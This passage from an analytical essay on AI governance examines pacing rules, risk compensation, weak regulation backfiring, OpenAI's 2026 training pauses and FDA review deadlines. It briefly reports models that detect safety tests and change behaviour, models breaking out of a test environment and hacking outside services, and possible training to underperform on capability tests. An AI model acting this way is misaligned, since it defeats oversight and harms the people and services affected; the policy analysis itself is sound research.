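The permitted pace can keep rising only if each new generation of AI raises the measure of the institution's speed. If that measure is the time taken to make a rule, the gains soon become small, because cutting the drafting from an afternoon to an hour barely shortens a process that lasts years. A count of documents can keep rising, because a model that writes ten times as fast can write ten times as many. The choice of measure therefore determines both whether the feedback starts and how long it can last.

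The evidence that output grows faster than judgement is strongest where people have to check what AI has written. At the software company that tripled its code changes, the share reviewed by a human fell by about a quarter. Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, goes further in an essay, arguing that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from one another, and are likely to destroy civic institutions. If that is right, judgement would get worse as output grew.

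That premise seems too pessimistic about some tools. STARA found legal provisions that human-made lists had missed, and San Francisco's officials could check each one before deciding what to abolish. A tool that helps officials notice things they can easily verify may well improve their judgement. The premise is more plausible for tools that write rules, reasons and replies, because checking those can take as long as writing them.

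### A simple model of the feedback

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. Let *C* be AI capability, which starts at 1, and let *a* be the yearly growth rate the rule allows. Assume developers always go as fast as the rule allows. If *a* stays at 0.2, then d*C*/d*t* = 0.2*C*, so *C* = e^(0.2*t*). Capability reaches 2.7 after five years and 5.0 after eight.

Now suppose that AI speeds up the institution, and that the permitted rate rises with the square root of capability, so *a* = 0.2 × *C*^0.5. When AI is four times as capable as at the start, the rule lets it grow twice as fast. The equation becomes

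d*C*/d*t* = 0.2 × *C*^1.5

Dividing both sides by *C*^1.5 and integrating from year 0, when *C* is 1, gives

2 × (1 − *C*^−0.5) = 0.2*t*

which rearranges to

*C* = 1 / (1 − 0.1*t*)²

After five years *C* is 1/0.5², or 4. After eight years it is 1/0.2², or 25. As *t* approaches ten years, the denominator approaches zero and *C* grows without limit.

In year ten, the rule would stop restraining real AI, and something else would have to limit its capabilities, which would still be finite. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses a similar loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, and lists computing power, energy, data, human decisions and diminishing returns among the possible limits. It adds that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself".

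The exponent of 0.5 is also invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With an exponent of 0.1, *C* would be 5.7 after eight years, not much above the 5.0 it reaches at a fixed rate, and it would not become infinite until year 50.

If the rule measures the whole process, a stage that only people can carry out limits how large *a* can get. In the invented 48-month example, an agency that drafted and analysed instantly would be at most 1.6 times as fast, so the permitted rate could rise from 0.2 to a maximum of 0.32. It would reach that maximum after three years and nine months, when *C*^0.5 reached 1.6. From then on, capability would grow exponentially at a constant rate of 0.32.

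| Years | *C* at a fixed rate of 0.2 | *C* when AI raises the rate | *C* when AI raises the rate to 0.32 at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 25 | 10 |
| 10 | 7.4 | No limit | 19 |

If the rule counted documents instead, the human stage would still slow the institution but would no longer limit the permitted rate. In year eight, the rule would allow AI to grow at a rate of 1.0, about three times the 0.32 that the institution could manage.

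### When a faster pace is justified

People who want faster institutions can reply that the limit ought to rise when institutions really improve. If a regulator used to need three years to notice and correct a harm and now needs one, keeping AI at the old pace would delay its benefits for little gain in safety. This is a good reply, and some formal work supports it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology whose development cannot be undone. People discover its dangers partly by developing it and partly by waiting. An adaptive speed limit, which changes as people learn more, works well in this model however the developer learns. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), finds that adjusting research quotas as the regulator's beliefs change can also be useful. But it also finds that poorly designed flexible rules can perform very badly under the worst possible learning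 process. A fixed tax on research, up to a hard quota, holds up well in its basic model.

Both papers justify a higher limit only when someone has learned more about the danger. An agency that publishes 200 rules instead of 20 has not necessarily learned anything about the next AI model.

When the limit rises also matters. Lifland and colleagues most want to slow AI at the later, more capable stages, when going too fast is riskier. Extra time is also more useful then, because smarter AI can help with safety research and governance. A rule that loosened as AI improved would instead restrain AI most while it was weak.

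### Whether stronger AI could make safety research keep up

If stronger AI also makes safety research more productive, protection might keep up with the danger even as the limit loosens. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, helps show what this would take.

In the model, AI labs divide their computing power among serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*. The hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe per month, is

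[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which adds up for as long as people use it. The danger of each step to a stronger model is *k*, which does not depend on how long the step takes. Knowledge reduces both *h* and *k*.

Gan fits the model to a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, in which AI takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 at full speed and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Those numbers are judgements, so the results describe a scenario and are not forecasts. In this scenario, a month of safety research using the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

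Three labs competing for a commercial prize put half their computing power into capability research and face the full 75% risk. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would put 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, take 69 months and face a 6% risk. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the risk would be 47%. If the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule without that limit on delay would reduce the risk to 3.8%.

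The equations allow safety research to become more productive as AI improves, but Gan holds its productivity constant in the main results and then tries higher values. If it were 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if racing labs kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Under the common rule, the limit also loosens and labs do more capability research, 0.22% instead of 0.06%, but their risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9% because safety research has actually made each level of capability less dangerous.

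More productive safety research can also be a reason to wait, because each month of delay then removes a larger share of the later hazard, although less hazard remains to remove. Six months of research removes about 40% of the later hazard at the fitted rate and about 64% at twice that rate.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows why this matters to a government that promises both to cap the monthly risk and to delay AI by no more than a year. In its scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows without any safety knowledge, so labs would need to halve the hazard nearly six times. Even if they put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months.

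The government has 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. A government that loosened its limit because it expected AI to make safety research more productive might discover too late that AI had not done so.

### When overseers need AI to understand AI

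A second loop does not depend on a pacing rule. As AI systems improve and become more complex, regulators depend more on AI to understand them, because they need it to read the systems' test results and activity logs. The most capable tools for this are likely to come from the companies that the regulators oversee.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that overseers can roughly follow the thinking of those they oversee. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, for example, but legislators with staff economists can still compare inflation with the target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. If one check is weak, the others still work. But overseers who cannot evaluate the work independently can't understand the explanation, ask useful questions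 or tell when someone deserves to be replaced, so all the checks weaken together.

Rost mainly considers an imagined superintelligence with powers of government, but expects the problem to become pressing earlier, as AI takes on advisory roles. The paper distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for studying the inside of a model, which Caputo hopes will reveal an AI's true reasons, would solve only the problem of hidden reasoning.

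The companion paper *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six oversight arrangements against six standards, including legitimacy and accountability. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI was strained on only one standard. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, was strained or failing on four, and AI companies' voluntary safety commitments were strained or failing on all six.

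Under the voluntary commitments, the companies write the standards, run the tests and decide what the results mean, a problem Rost calls "self-referential opacity". Making them publish more would not solve this, because no outside body is responsible for judging what they publish. The UK institute is an outside body, but it has to evaluate models that can detect safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and change their behaviour in response.

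One person assigned the ratings, and Rost offers the pattern only as a hypothesis. The most capable AI in the sample also had the weakest oversight arrangements, so either the AI's capability or the weak oversight could explain the failures. The good result for medical devices suggests that strong legal powers and long experience can still offset considerable disadvantages.

The argument also applies to a regulator that uses a company's model to assess that company, though Rost's cases do not include one. The regulator remains a separate body with its own powers, but its view of the evidence depends largely on the company's product.

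A regulator's use of the company's own model could matter even if the company is honest. Suppose the company's tests miss 20% of serious flaws, and a regulator's separate tool also misses 20%. If the two miss flaws independently, only 4% get past both. If the regulator instead uses the company's model and it misses the same flaws, 20% get through, and the second check produces a reassuring report without catching anything new.

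Under a pacing rule, the two loops would reinforce each other. A company that sold its regulator a faster reviewing tool would raise the regulator's measured speed, which would raise the permitted pace of the company's own products.

### Ways to break the loop

The obvious remedy is to base the rule on corrected errors instead of output, but a simple count of corrections would not work because an agency can raise it by making more errors. In the earlier example, when AI raised the agency's output from 20 rules a year to 200, the number of bad rules it fixed rose from two to five, but the share it fixed fell from 100% to 25%.

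The measure should therefore be the share of errors corrected and the time taken to correct them. An outside auditor could also plant known mistakes in an agency's files and record how many the staff caught. This would produce results within weeks, but only for the kinds of mistake the auditor thought of.

A government could instead fix the pace in advance, so that it would not depend on any measure of institutions. This removes the first premise. Gan proves that if a rule fixes how labs divide their computing power, the productivity of safety research does not affect when capabilities arrive. It still affects how dangerous they are when they do, though, so AI might arrive on schedule with far too little protection.

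A rule that fixes the shares of computing power also doesn't fix the pace of AI, because AI keeps making AI research faster. According to Lifland and colleagues, most of the extra time such a rule provides comes while AI is relatively weak. A limit on capability itself would come closer to fixing the pace, but officials would need a reliable way to measure capability, and companies might train models to do badly on the test.

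Companies might also break a limit that AI cannot loosen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, they race forever. They find it harder to hold back together if each can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them, so a fixed limit would still need inspectors.

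Human-only stages cap how fast the institution can go, as in the simple model. They work only if people have the time and authority to refuse. The 12-minute reviews that DOGE planned would have met a requirement for human review while adding little judgement. A legislature could reserve a few important decisions for people, such as whether to raise the limit. Stopping a system is another good candidate because, as Rost points out, officials can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works. But a human stage also slows an institution that has really improved, and a badly designed one may keep people waiting without giving them a proper hearing.

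Even with all these measures, regulators would still depend on companies to understand AI. To change that, they need their own tools and experts. The UK institute has released Inspect, its software for testing models, for anyone to use. An independent tool can be useful even if it is worse than the company's. If it missed 30% of serious flaws in the earlier example, regardless of whether the company's model caught them, 6% would get past both checks, compared with 20% when the regulator used the company's model.

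Independent assessors would also need protection from the people they assess. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press assessors to find their AI safe, and think it would be difficult to build an institution that could withstand this pressure. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) warns that government officials who see detailed feedback from reviews can learn how to get contested actions approved. A company that resubmitted a model until it passed could similarly learn how to get its models approved. The paper recommends limiting who can learn from review feedback, separating evaluation from deployment, and keeping ways to reverse contested actions quickly.

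These measures work best together. A legislature could set a fixed limit on AI capability that only a human vote could raise, and only after independent auditors had shown that institutions were correcting more of their errors. The limit would sometimes stay too low for months after institutions had improved, and people would wait longer for any benefits from the next models.

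## Whether better oversight leads to faster deployment

The circularity worry concerns institutions that produce more without judging better. But even if a regulator gets better at catching dangerous AI systems, companies may respond by releasing systems they would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation: people take more risk because they are better protected, which offsets some or all of the gain in safety. This can happen without a pacing rule, because a company only has to decide that better oversight allows it to take more risk.

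### Seat belts and stock cars

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety devices, such as seat belts and padded dashboards, that the US government had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that riskier driving and other offsets had cancelled virtually all of this gain. Some of his data suggested that the devices saved people inside cars while more pedestrians died. Drivers who speed up because they feel protected get home sooner, but the pedestrians they endanger get nothing in return. AI could have the same problem, because most of the people a dangerous system might harm have no share in its developer's profits.

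Many later studies found little or no compensation. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, using data on seat belt use from every US state, found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit, however, reported in 2007 that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on AI safety measures, cites similar research linking helmet rules in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play.

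The same paper describes Gerald Wilde's theory of "risk homeostasis", which holds that people keep to a target level of risk and so offset any gain in safety by taking more risks. The seat belt results are evidence against this as a general law. A better explanation of the mixed evidence is that people compensate most when fear of an accident was keeping them from something valuable. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, while a commuter saves a minute. AI companies competing for an enormous market are probably more like the racing driver. Compensation may also take years to appear, because drivers learn gradually that their cars are safer, so a short study can miss it.

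### A model with one developer

A simple model shows how large the effect could be even without competition. Other people do an amount *S* of safety work, and a developer then deploys a system of capability *C*. The system either causes a catastrophe at once, which the developer values at zero, or works, which it values at *C* + *k*. The constant *k* is how much better the developer considers life without the system than a catastrophe. The chance of survival is

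*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*)

Survival becomes less likely as capability rises and more likely as safety work increases. Doubling both leaves it unchanged. The developer chooses *C* to maximise its expected payoff, (*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S* = 0, so *C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is no greater than *k*, the developer deploys nothing. Above *k*, it deploys one more unit of capability for each extra unit of safety work.

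Suppose *k* is 1. When *S* is 2, the developer deploys one unit of capability and the chance of survival is 0.61. If *S* doubled to 4 and the developer still deployed one unit, the chance would rise to 0.78. But the developer responds by deploying three units, and the chance falls to 0.47. This is rational for the developer, because its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

| *S* | *C* with no ceiling | Chance of survival | *C* with a ceiling of 3 | Chance of survival |
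|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.78 |

The last two columns assume that the developer cannot go beyond three units, perhaps because it doesn't know how to build anything stronger. Once it reaches that limit, further safety work only raises the chance of survival. The chance of survival therefore falls until *S* is 4, then rises, getting back to 0.61 when *S* is 6. Aviation probably followed a similar path. Few people would have flown regularly in aircraft as dangerous as the earliest ones, so crashes could not kill many. Better aircraft attracted more passengers, which led to more crashes, but once flying was routine, further improvements mostly made each flight safer.

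The effect of safety work on survival depends on *k*. If the developer thought life without AI was no better than a catastrophe, *k* would be zero and the chance of survival would stay at 0.37 however much safety work others did. If it thought life without AI was worse than a catastrophe, safety work would make survival more likely. Safety work that benefits the developer can also leave members of the public worse off, because they may value life without AI much more than the developer does. For a citizen with a *k* of 10 who values capability as the developer does, the expected payoff falls from 10 to 6.7 and then to 6.1 as *S* rises from 1 to 2 to 4.

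These results assume that safety work helps at every level of capability. Suppose instead that *S* is 2 and a new safeguard raises the chance of surviving a one-unit system from 0.61 to 0.90 but does nothing for stronger systems. Deploying one unit would then have a payoff of 1.8, and deploying anything stronger would have a payoff below 1.2, so the developer would still deploy one unit and the public would keep the whole gain in safety.

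### When the safety comes from a regulator

Now let *S* be oversight capacity, meaning a regulator's ability to find dangerous flaws and get them fixed before they cause harm. The equations stay the same, but developers may misjudge how good the oversight is. Suppose an agency uses AI to publish twice as many test reports without finding any more flaws. *S* is still 2, but the developer believes it is 4 and deploys three units. The chance of survival is then e^(−3/2), or 0.22, compared with 0.61 if the agency had changed nothing. Using AI to publish more reports could therefore do more harm than leaving the agency slow, if the reports don't help it find more flaws.

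Oversight can also make a developer more cautious. If the developer had wrongly believed that *S* was 4, an accurate test showing that it was 2 would make the developer deploy one unit instead of three, raising the chance of survival from 0.22 to 0.61. Tests that reveal unexpected dangers tend to slow deployment, while protections that remove dangers may speed it up. Most regulators would do some of each, so a bigger budget for oversight could speed up or slow down deployment.

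The model assumes a developer that cares about the real risk. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a company under pressure from regulators, its staff or the public may instead choose whatever measures satisfy them, even if other measures would reduce risk more. If such a company mainly wants to pass a review, making the review faster but no stricter lets it release more systems, each as risky as before. Redwood, which researches AI safety, sees this as a reason to favour safeguards that outsiders can test and that work even if the company is not very sincere about them.

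A pacing rule could build compensation into the law. If it allowed capability equal to half of *S*, *C*/*S* would stay at 0.5 and the chance of survival at 0.61, however good oversight became. Some supporters of pacing might accept this, since people would get more benefit at the same risk. But better oversight would not make anyone safer, and a 0.61 chance of survival is far too low to hold constant.

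### What rivals do with a safety breakthrough

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive model of companies competing to build a risky technology. Each company can build a more capable product by accepting more risk.

For example, suppose two companies can each sell a careful version of a product, with a 2% risk of disaster, or an aggressive version, with a 10% risk. Both sell the careful one. A breakthrough then cuts each version's risk by 80%, to 0.4% and 2%. At 2%, the aggressive version is tempting, and neither company wants to lose customers by staying careful. If both switch, the risk from each product is 2%, the same as before the breakthrough. If the breakthrough had instead cut the risks by 95%, the aggressive version's risk would have been 0.5%, and the public would have been safer even after the switch.

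If both companies were already selling the aggressive version and couldn't build anything stronger, the first breakthrough would have cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, therefore suggests that safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious and are already at the limit of performance. Companies that are holding back have room to take more risk, and small improvements may just encourage them to do so.

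Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is very unlikely to increase the total risk in practice. In its model, that happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the competition. The one-developer model makes a similar assumption about safety work, so its falling chance of survival is better evidence that full compensation is possible than that it is likely. But Modeling Cooperation also notes that its model leaves out the possibility that safety research may help companies build stronger systems, which would raise the limit on performance and give them more room to take risks.

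Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result in a model of two firms and a rising safety threshold, which could represent how well institutions are prepared. The faster the threshold rises, the more easily the firms can pace themselves. Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and disasters occur at a constant rate of 0.3 whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. If the threshold rises at half the top speed of development, the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it rises at nine-tenths of that speed, they can, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm could do better by slowing down even if its rival kept racing.

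A firm gives up less by holding back when it can still advance at nine-tenths of full speed without risk. This is a good argument for faster institutions, as long as they reduce the danger. But if the risk starts at zero and grows steadily as firms exceed the safe speed, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as development.

Better monitoring can also have mixed effects. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each prefer to stop if, and only if, the other stops too. Each suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If firms learn of a stop sooner, each loses less by waiting for the other to go first. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore first destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, then restore it once detection is fast enough. A regulator that improved its monitoring only somewhat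 might increase racing for a while.

Companies that are behind may respond most strongly to better oversight. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. Because this was a game, it is weak evidence of how much real companies would speed up deployment in response to better oversight, but it suggests that regulators should also watch companies behind the market leader.

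### How a weak rule can lower safety

A regulator can also reduce safety by leading one company to leave safety work to another. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The specialist can add to the system's safety but cannot reduce it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's spending on safety equals the square of the amount of safety it adds.

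If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.50. The table shows what the equations imply when the law sets a minimum for the specialist's final product but none for the general-purpose company.

| Minimum for the specialist | Added by the general-purpose company | Added by the specialist | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
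| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A legal minimum of 0.40 lowers final safety by a fifth. The general-purpose company stops spending on safety because it knows the law will make the specialist reach 0.40 anyway. The specialist's profit falls from 0.19 to 0.04, but it stays in business. With a minimum of 0.30, the general-purpose company would earn too little from the final product to make it worthwhile to stop spending on safety.

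Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum has this effect however the companies split the revenue, provided each gets a share. But the minimum has to be lower than the level of safety the companies would have reached without it. A regulator can avoid the effect by setting a higher minimum or by regulating both companies. If the general-purpose company has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and, with an equal split, each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do the same.

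This resembles risk compensation, because protection in one place gives someone else a reason to relax, but it differs in that neither company builds anything more capable. Laws on particular uses of AI, such as Utah's rules for mental health chatbots, mostly bind the specialist. It is unknown whether they lead the companies that build the underlying models to reduce their own efforts. Where one general-purpose model serves thousands of specialists, a minimum standard for a single use would probably have little effect on the model's maker.

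### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Some AI companies already make deployment conditional on safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. With suitable tools, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra rather than ruling out its release. Better safeguards thus allowed the release of a more dangerous model, which the framework is designed to allow but which is also what risk compensation would look like.

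OpenAI has paused training twice. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions, such as slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping.

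The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says it began after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October that the company had also resumed internal use of its most advanced systems.

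During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would extend the checks to training, whereas OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assesses the risks of models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are thorough arguments from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

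These events fit two explanations. OpenAI may have had a fixed limit on acceptable risk, stopped when its containment fell short and restarted once the containment was good enough, which would be sound gating. Or the new containment may have made the company comfortable with training that it would otherwise have postponed or abandoned, in which case the risk from that training would offset some of the added safety. An outsider would see the same pause, new safeguards and restart in both cases.

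### Telling gating from compensation

How much new safeguards reduce risk depends on what the company would have done without them. Suppose a company does ten training runs a month, each with a 2% chance that a model escapes. The chance of at least one escape in a month is then 18%. If new containment cuts the chance per run to 0.5%, the monthly chance falls to 5% if the company still does ten runs, but returns to 18% if it does 40.

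That looks like full compensation, but the company may have planned to expand to 40 runs anyway. In that case, the monthly chance would have been 55% without the new containment, so the containment prevented most of the danger. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need the company's training plans from before the pause, including the number and size of runs and the models' expected capabilities. Going well beyond those plans after restarting would suggest compensation, though the company might instead have expanded because it acquired more computing power or faced a new competitor.

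Investigators would also want to know when the company wrote its conditions for restarting. Conditions written before the pause and then met would support the gating explanation. If the company wrote them afterwards, or relaxed them as the pause grew expensive, it may have decided to restart first and fitted the conditions to that decision. Records of attempted escapes per run would show whether the containment worked, provided the company looked equally hard for attempts before and after. Outsiders would also need to consider how much damage an escaped model could do, since one escape by a stronger model may be worse than several by weaker ones.

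Another failed safeguard test would be the most informative event, because a company that gates deployment soundly should stop again even if a rival is about to overtake it. OpenAI's second pause is some evidence that it will stop more than once. But the pause lasted only 11 days, which suggests that safety concerns hold the company back only a little. If so, it is already deploying nearly as fast as it can, and better safeguards should bring a real safety gain, with little of it offset by faster deployment. That could change if companies develop systems that promise enormous benefits but seem too dangerous to use. Safety concerns would then hold them back much more, and a modest improvement in safeguards might be enough to make them go ahead.

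### Partial compensation and binding limits

The usual reply to worries about risk compensation is that it rarely cancels the whole gain. Modeling Cooperation says this of seat belts and bicycle helmets, though it expects competition to make compensation worse in AI. In Gan's scenario, racing labs sped up as safety research became more productive. This cancelled only about a quarter of the reduction in risk, so competition need not eliminate the benefit. Companies also take time to respond, so even a gain that eventually disappears may protect people for months or years.

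A government can restrict compensation by limiting capability. In the one-developer model, with a legal limit of one unit of capability, raising *S* from 2 to 12 would raise the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.92, because the developer could not use any of the gain to increase capability. The limit has an effect only if it is lower than the capability the developer would otherwise choose. A limit of 20 units would not change the developer's behavior until *S* reached 21. Medicines regulators have a comparable power, since companies may not sell a new drug without approval.

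A limit on every company would also remove the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival, although it might not bind foreign competitors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts that companies cannot manage this alone, and calls for the labs to act collectively and for governments to intervene. The company has proposed limits that rise with confidence in safety, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a company would pass it. If companies judged for themselves how confident to be, such limits would do little to prevent compensation.

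A permanent limit would also deny people benefits that had become safe enough to accept. The citizen with a *k* of 10 would want no deployment until *S* reached 10. When *S* was 12, that citizen would prefer a limit of two units to a limit of one, while the developer, left to itself, would deploy 11. Both want capability to rise as safety improves, but they disagree about when the rise should start.

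A legislature could split each gain between safety and capability by raising the limit more slowly than oversight improves. If *S* doubled from 2 to 4 and the limit rose from 1 to 1.5, people would have systems 50% more capable, and the chance of survival would still rise from 0.61 to 0.69.

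## What happened when drug review was made faster

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the kind of power over medicines that the MONITOR Act would create over advanced AI, because a company may not sell a new drug until the agency approves it. In 1992 Congress gave the FDA deadlines and more money for reviewers so that it would decide faster. New drugs then reached patients much sooner, and patients probably gained more from this than they lost. Researchers still disagree about whether drugs approved just before a deadline were less safe than others.

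### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to employ more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide 90% of applications on time. It had six months for "priority" drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments or have no satisfactory alternative, and 12 months for the rest. Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to 10 months in 1997.

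If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that a late decision is obvious at once, while a bad one may take years to discover. A deadline therefore rewards speed more reliably than good judgement.

The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The 2001 average is well above the deadlines because each deadline covers one decision, and the FDA can meet it by sending an application back to the company for more work. The comparison doesn't show how much reviews would have sped up without the Act.

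### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues studied the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. For other drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month under the first deadline and in the tenth under the second, a shift that is hard to explain unless the deadline caused it.

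It is much less certain that the rush made drugs more dangerous. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found more safety problems among drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the paper's data. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but said the FDA's records had gaps too. He published his raw data and a correction.

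*Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, from KFF Health News, gives corrected figures: 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings make a large difference.

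One of the drugs approved at the deadline was Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, according to *News Briefs*. Drugs approved earlier and drugs that missed the deadline both had fewer problems than those approved at it. If deadline approvals looked worse only because reviewers approved simple drugs early and left difficult ones until the deadline, and not because they rushed, the drugs that missed it would probably have been at least as risky. Other differences could still matter. For example, if doctors prescribed the deadline drugs to more people, rare side effects would have been more likely to come to light.

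The 2012 paper adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Among 337 drugs, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for those approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32. For a drug that would otherwise have a 2% chance of withdrawal, that interval implies a chance between 3% and 39%.

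In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered clear errors in this data, controlled for more differences between drugs, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. This was not an independent check, because Nardinelli is the FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study. Still, a link that disappears after such changes is weak support for a claim that deadlines cause deaths. With so few withdrawals, though, even a real effect could be statistically insignificant.

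If the rush does harm patients, it may be by leaving less time for the last steps of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried that the agency was rushing to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. With a few more weeks, the FDA might still have approved some of these drugs, but with better warnings.

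### What patients gained from earlier access

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, proposed a way to weigh the speed of drug review against safety. Their 2005 working paper, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the Act had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, for a net gain of at least 124,000.

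The loss estimate is based on drugs that companies submitted under the Act and later withdrew for safety reasons. This could overstate the harm, since the FDA might have approved some of those drugs without the Act. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

Philipson and Sun estimate that faster reviews produced benefits of $18–31 billion for patients and companies together, while reduced safety cost at most $5.6–16.6 billion. With the lowest benefit and the highest cost, the net gain is only $1.4 billion. Critics argue that the data understate the harm from withdrawn drugs, particularly Vioxx, and a slightly higher estimate of harm would turn that gain into a loss.

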